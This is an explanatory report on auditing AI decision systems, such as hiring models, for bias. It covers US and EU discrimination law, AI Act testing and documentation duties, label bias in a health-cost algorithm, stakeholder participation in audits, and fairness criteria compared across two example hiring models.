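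An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and people can still sue under Title VII without the government's help. In one private case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. An employer that stopped testing because the EEOC had stopped enforcement would be taking a considerable risk, especially as a later administration could resume it.

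### The argument over disparate impact

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues against liability for unequal outcomes on the grounds that they do not show discrimination. Groups may differ in education, experience or interest for reasons outside an employer's control. An employer that fears a lawsuit over its selection rates has an incentive to balance them by race, which would itself be unequal treatment and, on this view, unconstitutional.

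Defenders of disparate impact liability reply that a disparity alone does not make an employer liable. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that an employer escapes liability if business necessity justifies the practice. The employer in *Griggs* could have kept its tests by showing that they predicted job performance. Without disparate impact liability, it could have kept useless tests as long as nobody could prove a discriminatory motive. Under the same condition, an employer could keep using a model that had learned from biased recruiters.

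The objection is sound if employers respond to a disparity by quietly adjusting results until the numbers look safe, but it is much weaker if they validate the procedure or replace it with a better one. Two legal rules already discourage adjustment. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, or otherwise altering the results on that basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact, and it had none.

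Both rules affect how developers can repair a model. Setting a separate threshold for each group is a standard way to equalise error rates, but it is probably unlawful in American hiring when the groups are races or sexes. *Ricci* also gives employers a reason to test before deployment, when they can still choose among models without revoking anyone's result.

Under the doctrine, employers bear the cost of defending a practice even when it is sound. Validation takes data and specialists, so a small firm may find it cheaper to drop a useful test. This practical weakness seems a good reason to make validation easier, but a weaker one for leaving unjustified practices without any remedy.

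### State law

The executive order also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes. For now, employers still have to follow the state rules.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the use has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using postcodes as a proxy for such a group and requires them to notify people that they are using AI for these decisions. The law does not require testing or set a numerical threshold, but because liability depends on the effect, employers cannot know whether they are complying unless they compare outcomes between groups.

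California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They also do not require testing, but evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. So are the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. An employer that presents a worst-group accuracy figure may be asked what else it tested, and a developer who had replaced Model 1 with Model 2 would find that question hard to answer.

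Colorado's 2024 AI law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and required organisations using high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law, then repealed both requirements with SB 26-189 before either had applied. An audit plan written for the 2024 law is therefore based on duties that no longer exist, although Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still covers employers who use such systems.

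New York City's Local Law 144 is the exception in naming a statistic, since the independent audits it requires must report impact ratios.

### Discrimination law in the EU

EU discrimination law already applies to models, regardless of when the AI Act's provisions take effect. The EU counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. EU law has no four-fifths rule, so courts and equality bodies judge the size of a disadvantage case by case.

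*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes two decisions about Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of the people who saw the preschool teacher advertisements and 6% of those who saw the mechanic advertisements. The Dutch human rights institute found the delivery discriminatory in February 2025, and the French equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

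Meta, which rejects the French ruling, replied that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. This is in effect a defence based on accuracy, but the regulators were concerned with who saw the advertisements. A system could predict clicks equally well for women and men and still produce those figures, because past clicks reflect who already does these jobs.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

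The AI Act also requires testing and documentation for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An employer that builds and uses its own hiring model is both provider and deployer.

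Article 10 of the AI Act, as amended, requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

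Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. For the hiring model, they must state that "suitable" stands for a recruiter's verdict and explain why that verdict is an acceptable substitute for ability. Worst-group accuracy cannot test this assumption, because it is calculated as if the label were correct. Article 10 does not specify a metric, though unusually low accuracy for one group could reveal that the data represent that group badly.

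Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. "Robustness" here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, so a developer who cites subgroup robustness here is describing a different property. The article also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, such as a hiring model retrained on the careers of people it selected.

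The technical documentation comes closest to asking for worst-group accuracy. Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to record, among other things:

- the degree of accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom they intend the system to be used, as well as the expected overall accuracy
- the metrics they used to measure accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts"
- why those performance metrics suit the system
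- what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by those responsible.

A developer that has calculated worst-group accuracy has already measured the accuracy of every group, and should report all of those figures for the first item. The second item needs a separate measurement, because accuracy by group would not show Model 2's unequal selection rates. The duty to record trade-offs should also require the developer to include Model 1 in the file if it rejected that model for the sake of accuracy.

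Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A developer who tries ten fairness measures and then reports the one that improved does not meet this requirement.

Providers must keep the documentation for ten years. Authorities can inspect it, but the public generally cannot. Most providers assess their own compliance, and Napolitano notes that a provider may even declare that its system is not high-risk.

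### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring model, even though the model is high-risk.

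The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms they may suffer. It also sets out how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

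A fundamental rights impact assessment does not have to include any particular statistic. The deployer must take account of the information the provider supplies, which may include accuracy by group, but a welfare office, for example, would still have to work out how a wrong refusal affects a claimant. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

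### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays with standards and national authorities. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

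According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 comes under these requirements only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. An auditor should find out when the system first went on the market and what has changed since.

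### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Auditors can't measure anything by group without knowing who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so an auditor can compare older and younger applicants under the ordinary data protection rules.

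The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. The amendments, in force since July 2026, move this permission to a new Article 4a and extend it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that harmful bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system and from systems outside the high-risk list. An employer that buys a hiring tool can now rely on Article 4a to use this data when it tests the tool for bias.

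The Commission had proposed to allow such processing where it was "necessary", but the legislators restored "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The processing is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must pseudonymise and secure the data, limit access and document why it needed them. It may not share the data with other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

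These last two conditions could make auditing awkward. An outside auditor may have to run tests inside the organisation's systems, or supply code and receive only totals. An auditor who returns a year later may find the earlier figures but not the records needed to recalculate them. It would be sensible to decide before deletion which tables to keep, with enough detail to calculate more than one measure. Article 4a permits deployers to test but does not oblige them to.

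### The draft standard on bias

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. Providers can comply in other ways, but those who follow a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the standard for bias will be EN 18283, which the Commission requested to support the Act's rules on data. *Standardised bias?* points out that earlier European documents on unwanted bias were only technical specifications and reports.

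prEN 18283 is still a draft, as the "pr" in its name indicates, and it opened for public comment in October 2026. DIN, the German standards body, sells an English version dated November 2026. According to DIN's catalogue entry, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the scope includes bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from design choices in the algorithm.

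Napolitano sets out what the draft would require of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes sex, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and it also has entries that auditors seldom test, such as language and property.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify it. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise all bias metrics at once.
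3. Fix the tolerances for error before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.
5. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

The provider must show that the system is acceptable, which can reverse the result of a conventional significance test. Suppose a provider allows a gap of five percentage points in true positive rates, and a small test measures a gap of three points with a margin of error of five. The true gap could be as large as eight points, so the provider has not shown that it is within tolerance, though it might announce that the system is fair because the difference is not statistically significant. If a larger test measures a gap of three points with a margin of one, the system passes even though the difference is statistically significant.

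For the hiring model, one entry in the profile might be the risk that qualified members of group B are wrongly rejected, with the gap in true positive rates as its metric and a tolerance of five points. Model 2, with a gap of 24 points, would fail. The draft leaves the choice of metric to the provider, who could instead name worst-group accuracy with a minimum of 75%, which Model 2 would meet. But the provider would have to justify that choice, and this would be hard because accuracy in group B rose by rejecting more people, which is the harm the metric is supposed to detect. Worst-group accuracy would be easier to justify for a different risk, such as a transcription tool misunderstanding some accents, where every error harms the speaker in much the same way.

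Napolitano's main criticism is that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose or how large a gap it would accept. Leaving outcome testing optional is at least as serious a problem, because a model's output can be within tolerance while recruiters follow its advice for one group and ignore it for another.

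### The requirements side by side

| Regime | Who must test | Quantity named | What to justify or record | Is worst-group accuracy alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, Title VII | Nobody by statute, but the Uniform Guidelines expect employers to check yearly | Selection rates and impact ratio, in the Guidelines | Job relatedness, business necessity, response to alternatives | No |
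| US lending and housing | No general duty | None in the statutes | Business justification, alternatives | No |
| Illinois | No express duty | None | Notice that the employer uses AI | No, since liability follows the effect |
| California employment rules | No express duty, but testing affects claims and defences | None | Scope, quality and results of tests, and the response; four years of data | No |
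| Colorado after SB 26-189 | No duty under the repealed provisions | None | The impact assessments are gone | No, under ordinary discrimination law |
| EU discrimination law | No general duty | None | Legitimate aim, appropriate and necessary means | No |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | None | Possible biases, data gaps, what the data measure | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, with the metric left open | Accuracy levels in the instructions | It could serve as one declared metric |
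| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy for specific groups; discriminatory impacts, with the metric left open | Choice of metrics, trade-offs, signed test reports | No, but the group accuracies behind it cover one item |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, users of credit and some insurance systems | None | Affected groups, specific harms, oversight, complaints | No |
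| prEN 18283 (draft) | Providers who choose to follow it | One metric for each risk, chosen by the provider | Groups, metrics, tolerances, bias profile | Only for a risk where it is the justified metric |

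## Setting the scope with the people affected

Discrimination law and the AI Act leave auditors and developers to decide which harms to look for in a particular system. They have to decide before they measure anything, because an error that hardly matters in one system can be disastrous in another.

When someone reports possible child abuse to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff see a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) and decide whether to investigate. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, explain that the score comes from government records, including criminal history and use of public assistance. An auditor of such a tool could set the scope in five steps:

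1. Name the decision. Here it is whether to investigate a report. Staff make that decision with the score in front of them, so testing the score alone would cover only part of it.
2. List the people subject to the decision. They include the child, the parents and anyone else accused, none of whom uses the software.
3. Work out whether a positive prediction brings a benefit or a burden. A high AFST score can lead to an investigation, so a false positive may be an ordeal for an innocent family. In a hospital programme that gives sick patients extra nursing, a false positive wastes a place and a false negative leaves someone without help.
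4. List the possible harms. People may lose an opportunity, such as a job or a loan. They may get worse service, for example from speech software that mishears their accent. Or the output may demean them, as a stereotyped picture of their community would. Accuracy by group is most useful for finding worse service, and it cannot detect demeaning output.
5. Ask whether anyone should use a model for this decision, and what would happen without one.

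An auditor who arrives after an institution has chosen a system's objective can easily skip the last step. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that such an audit may certify an unequal policy. They want audits to record who defined the problem, who controls the data and the model, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. For instance, a welfare system may cut an agency's costs by leaving claimants to gather documents and file appeals. Some frameworks already cover part of this. The US standards institute NIST asks organisations to decide whether to go ahead with each system, and UNESCO, in its impact assessment, asks whether adopting AI is justified.

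Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors have no mandate to make policy, but they point out that whoever set the objective made a policy choice, and an auditor can at least record who it was and why they made it. Auditors who depend on developers for work may still avoid the subject. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a paper on non-expert audits of search results, notes that a market in expert audits may discourage auditors from challenging the status quo, and gives this as one reason to involve the public.

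### Why accuracy cannot reveal a biased label

After establishing what the decision is for, the auditor checks the label. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants from group B could do a job well, but recruiters marked only 40 of those 50 "suitable" and everyone else "unsuitable". A model that copies the recruiters exactly scores 100% accuracy for group B against these labels, although it rejects a fifth of the capable applicants. A model that advances exactly the 50 capable applicants scores 90%, because the ten whom the recruiters mislabeled count as errors. If group B has the lowest accuracy of any group under the second model, a developer who chooses by worst-group accuracy will pick the model that repeats the recruiters' bias.

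Accuracy would not reveal this even with more data of the same kind, because the predictions and labels would be the same whether 40, 50 or 60 applicants were capable. True and false positive rates and calibration have the same limitation. Selection rates do not depend on the label, so a gap in them can raise suspicion, but it could also reflect a real difference between the groups.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health

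To find a faulty label, an auditor needs a second measure of the same thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, their study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. The hospital they worked with automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores for its programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered enrolling them.

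The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm was well calibrated on costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

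Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on barriers such as transport and work, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of costs therefore understated Black patients' needs.

They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual health, which no model has in advance, although Ragnedda and Ruiu present the rise as the effect of using a better label. The researchers who ran the simulation also trained three models in the same way on different labels and tested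 them on held-out patients, which gives a more realistic guide to that effect. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
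| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, with the improvement planned for a later version, but it shows that a developer can sometimes remove most of a bias without a special fairness method.

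### Testing a label against a second measure

The same approach works for other systems. Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises developers to state the ideal target before they touch the data, and TechTarget describes its screening table, which lists each algorithm's ideal target, actual target and risk of bias. Combined with the method Obermeyer and colleagues used, this gives a six-step test:

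1. Write down what the decision-maker would ideally know about each person, such as how well an applicant would do the job.
2. Beside it, write down the label, such as a recruiter's verdict, and list reasons why the two might differ more for some groups than for others.
3. Find a second measure of the ideal target that comes from different people or a different process.
4. Sort people into bands by the model's score. Within each band, compare the groups' averages on the second measure.
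5. Make the same comparison using the label. If the groups match on the label but differ on the second measure, suspect the label. If they differ on both, the model may also fit one group badly.
6. Train another model on the second measure, or on a mixture of the two, and see how the selected group changes.

If R is the score and H is the second measure, the comparison in step 4 looks for departures from

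average H given R, in group A = average H given R, in group B

Employers also have the problem that they see job performance only for people they hired. They could instead give a work test to a random sample of applicants and have assessors mark it without knowing who took it. If applicants with model scores between 0.4 and 0.5 average 60 marks in group A and 68 in group B, the model underrates group B, possibly because of the recruiters' verdicts.

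A second measure can also be flawed. Patients who see a doctor less often get fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions may miss some illness. In the hospital study, these missed diagnoses would probably have made the racial gap look smaller than it was, and the laboratory results agreed with the diagnoses. Supervisors' ratings are a riskier choice for a hiring audit. Supervisors may share the recruiters' prejudices, so agreement between the two measures would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

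### What data cannot settle

Suppose one child welfare model misses 10 children at risk and causes 100 needless investigations, while another misses 20 and causes 50. The second makes 70 errors instead of 110, but it is better only if missing a child is less than five times as bad as investigating an innocent family. An auditor can estimate the number of each kind of error from data, but someone has to judge how bad each kind is.

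Data alone cannot settle which harms count, which groups to examine or how large a gap is tolerable. It can show that a gap exists or that a stricter limit would reduce accuracy, but not whether that reduction is acceptable. People who live with the model's decisions have a strong claim to be heard on these points, and they may also know about harms that the auditor has never considered.

### What people chose when researchers asked them

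Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people about a tool like the AFST. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants examined synthetic cases based on the county's data and judged three fairness criteria for each of five attributes, including race. Participants supported equalized odds in 66.7% of answers, equal rates of high-risk predictions in 43.3%, and leaving the attribute out of the model in 41.7%.

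The participants disagreed about nearly everything else. They split evenly over whether a fair tool should flag the same share of families from each race. Most who discussed levelling down opposed it, but one parent was willing to lower accuracy for one group to match another's. One student thought larger groups should get higher accuracy because this would help more children, which goes against the idea behind worst-group accuracy. Another wanted higher accuracy for children who were not white, because they faced more risk. Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and were unanimous on only one.

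Some of the disagreement arose because participants interpreted the questions differently. When asked about equal rates, some considered whether they would be enough for fairness, others whether they were necessary, and others whether the tool should be forced to produce them. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide. An auditor who asks a yes-or-no question should specify which of these meanings is intended. The paper reports no change to the county's tool as a result of the interviews.

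Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave people without AI expertise more of an auditor's job. They recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of the 26 who judged fairness by the model's results. Each person explored a credit-rating model, chose which features to check for unfairness, picked a fairness measure for each, and set the largest acceptable departure from perfect fairness. They chose about six features on average, most often gender, foreign-worker status and age. Fifteen people also wanted to check whether the model treated applicants differently depending on whether they had a telephone, which an auditor working from a list of protected attributes would not have tested.

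None of the participants chose demographic parity, although US hiring cases start with selection rates. The most popular measure was a simple test of counterfactual fairness that changes only one feature in a person's record. Participants liked it because it seemed to remove irrelevant influences. But the hospital algorithm would have passed this test for race, since race was not among its inputs. Participants can explain what they want a measure to protect, but the auditor should still check that the measure they choose protects it.

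Luo and colleagues also report that participants were stricter than experts. For several common pairings of feature and measure, participants tolerated an average gap of between 3.2% and 6%, compared with a common expert limit of 10% and the 20% implied by the four-fifths rule. However, participants did not have to say how many loans or how much accuracy they would give up to meet these limits. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, also weakens the claim that participants are stricter, because the limits its 18 participants set for gaps between groups ranged from zero to 30% and averaged about 9%.

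That earlier study also tested whether people could agree on a fairness measure for the credit model. After individual sessions, the 18 participants met in three teams to choose one. One team voted by majority until it tied with three votes on each side, then discussed its way to a compromise. Another accepted only unanimous decisions and got stuck. In the third, two members led a debate and did most of the talking. All three teams eventually combined counterfactual fairness with equal selection rates among people who were alike in some relevant respect, such as savings, but they disagreed about which should come first. Both credit studies used prototypes, so neither changed how a lender treated anyone.

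In other recent work, people look for harms instead of choosing statistics. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops where educators in Hawai'i examined AI output for bias. One participant said a generated picture looked nothing like a Hawaiian classroom, though someone in Kansas might accept it. Most participants found an example about pineapple picking offensive, but some at the second workshop saw no bias in it. The researchers connect such differences to how well people knew the local culture, so just inviting teachers in Hawai'i would not ensure that someone recognised the harm.

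*Queering the Audits* (2026) reports that queer community members with no auditing experience identified concrete harms when given a structured list of harm types and guided questions. They worked with hypothetical scenarios, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work as well on a deployed system.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Representativeness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
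| Interviews | One to two hours per person, with a researcher present each time | Small samples, but can reach people who would not speak in public | Low, since the auditor decides what to do with the answers |
| Workshops | Less staff time per person, but organisers must prepare examples and lead the session | Limited to people who can attend; confident speakers may dominate | Usually low, unless the organisation has promised to respond |
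| Panels with a vote | High, since members need training and time to deliberate | Organisers can balance the membership, but a majority can still outvote a minority | High only if the vote binds someone |
| Audits led by users or communities | Training, tools and often a lot of volunteers' time | Good at reaching those who have noticed a problem, poor for estimating how common it is | Control over what to investigate, but seldom over what the developer does next |

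Payments to participants are usually a small part of the budget. Luo and colleagues gave each of the 30 participants in their 2025 study a £15 voucher, £450 in total. But the sessions lasted nearly two hours each and took about 55 hours of a researcher's time. The voucher came to roughly £8 an hour, which may be too little to attract people who would lose wages by taking part.

Auditors of a hiring model might sensibly start with workshops to find harms, then interview rejected applicants privately and leave questions about tolerances to a panel. If the panel is a standing one, like the client council that Amsterdam consulted about its welfare model, they don't have to train new people for each audit.

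Formal audits with public participation still seem fairly rare. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects that documented some way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions. Only six were participatory audits and six were public consultations, while 39 were community-led projects. Participation took place during problem definition in 85 projects, but during model development in only nine. The collection favours projects with an English-language web presence, so these figures do not show how common each type is worldwide.

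### Consultation without influence

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public agencies routinely hold meetings, count the people who came and carry on as before, because of what the agencies choose to record. They analysed 22 documents about three American cases.

In Allegheny County, officials cited six project-specific meetings as evidence of community engagement with the AFST. The external stakeholders named in the records were professionals and organisations, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents in the study lists families scored by the tool as participants. The official documents also do not record anyone objecting that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting, although families had raised this objection in separate research.

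Detroit residents told the city council that police use of facial recognition targeted Black people, and some wanted it stopped. The council still renewed the contract in 2020. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for emergencies and let the police define them.

Oakland gave the public more power. Its council can approve surveillance technology only after considering a Privacy Advisory Commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

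Pandey and Saxena chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the study cannot show how often consultation fails. Official documents may also omit changes that staff made after an informal conversation. Still, the Oakland case suggests a practical remedy of making consultation a condition of approval and giving the people consulted enough staff and information to use it. For fundamental rights impact assessments, EU law encourages involving affected groups but does not generally require it.

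Better records could also help. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to a change in the system or its governance, and requires intermediaries to be identified as such. Mushkani's minimum record includes who took part, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. Pandey and Saxena would object that records like these have no room for a demand to abandon the system. An auditor can partly address this by recording such demands in participants' own words and asking whoever has the authority to cancel the project to reply in writing, with reasons, so that readers can judge any refusal.

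### Unrepresentative panels and outvoted minorities

Participants are seldom typical of the people affected. For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview parents involved with Allegheny's child welfare system, or any children. In the 2025 credit study, 19 of the 30 participants were in their twenties and all but one had a degree. Neither group's views can establish what the public considers fair.

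How representative the participants need to be depends on what the auditor asks them. A single person can identify a harm, and the auditor can then test for it in the data, so a search for harms needs people with varied experience more than a representative sample. Representativeness matters more when participants are asked how large a gap everyone must tolerate. The auditor should then report who took part and how opinions differed between groups, and avoid presenting the average opinion of 12 people as a community's view.

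Even a perfectly representative panel could let a majority override a minority. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses a simplified model in which a system averages the preferences of a majority and a disadvantaged minority. Members of each group share the same preferences but can misreport them. Whenever this leads to a pure strategy equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing what it reports, the majority gets its way completely.

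For example, suppose a panel votes on the largest acceptable gap in true positive rates, and the limit is set at the average vote. Seventy per cent of the panel want a limit of 10 points, and the other 30% want 2 points. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 7.6. If the minority asks for zero to lower the average, the majority can ask for about 14.3, which brings it to 10. The minority cannot ask for less than zero, so it cannot lower the average again. Using the preference of one randomly chosen panel member would remove the reason to exaggerate, but the paper warns that this method has other serious flaws, and few organisations would want to defend a fairness limit chosen at random.

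The better reply is to restrict what a vote can decide. No panel can vote away a legal duty, and an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory model by showing that most applicants were happy with it. An auditor can also let any participant add a harm or group to the test list without majority support, and use votes only to order the work or choose among limits that already meet the law. This makes the list longer and the audit more expensive, but it stops a majority from removing a minority's complaint before anyone investigates it.

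## Choosing fairness criteria and tolerances

Someone has to choose which gap between groups to measure before a panel can vote on the largest acceptable gap. Closing one gap can widen another, and this is often unavoidable when base rates differ between groups. An auditor therefore needs to know what each fairness criterion requires, which criteria conflict, and how to choose among them before seeing any results.

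### The criteria and the complaints behind them

In the table, Y is the label (1 for "qualified"), Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 for "advance") and R is the model's score. P(Ŷ = 1 given group) is the share of a group that the model advances, and "equal" means equal across groups. The formulas for the group measures follow *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026).

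| Criterion | Formula | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 given group) is equal | "You select fewer people from my group." |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and group) is equal | "I was qualified, and qualified people from the other group had a better chance." |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity holds, and P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0 and group) is equal | The same, and "You make more generous mistakes for them." |
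| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1 and group) is equal | "Your recommendations are less reliable for my group, so managers discount them." |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given R = r and group) is equal at every score r | "My 0.6 is worth more than their 0.6." |
| Minimax fairness | minimise over models f: max over groups g of error(f, g) | "The model works badly for us, and you could have built a better one." |
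| Individual fairness | f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most d(x, x′) | "Someone with nearly the same record got an interview." |
| Counterfactual fairness | f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) | "You would have picked me if I were white." |

Demographic parity is the only group criterion here that does not depend on the label. A variant, conditional demographic parity, compares selection rates only among people who match on a legitimate factor, such as qualifications. Matching on a proxy for race, such as the school a person attended, can hide a racial disparity.

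Predictive parity compares positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct, across groups. A calibrated score can still violate it. If most of the applicants advanced from one group score 0.9 and most of those from the other score 0.6, their PPVs will differ even though people with the same score are equally likely to have a positive label in either group. Some researchers use a stricter definition of calibration, under which, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 must have a positive label.

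Worst-group accuracy equals one minus the largest group error, so maximizing it minimizes that error, which is the goal of minimax fairness. A similar principle in political philosophy, made famous by John Rawls, tolerates inequalities that benefit the worst-off. If only some mistakes matter, an auditor can apply the minimax criterion to the rate of those mistakes, such as the false negative rate, instead of overall error.

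In the formula for individual fairness, d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. The criterion is empty until someone defines d, and people who disagree about fairness will probably also disagree about d. Grazioso and colleagues compare this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that "treat like cases alike" means little until we know which likenesses count.

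In counterfactual fairness, X(a) is the record a person would have had with attribute a. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant, and ask which white Bob to compare him with. The white Bob might have been born to different parents, or Bob's own parents might have been white, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Testers can send a model matched applications that differ only in a name, but this doesn't capture how the rest of a person's record might have differed had they been of another race.

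### The measures for the two hiring models

The two hiring models from earlier give the following figures, with gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | Model 1, A | Model 1, B | Gap | Model 2, A | Model 2, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 52% | 50% | 2 | 60% | 36% | 24 |
| True positive rate | 84% | 76% | 8 | 90% | 66% | 24 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 24% | 4 | 30% | 6% | 24 |
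| PPV | 80.8% | 76.0% | 4.8 | 75.0% | 91.7% | 16.7 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 76% | 6 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

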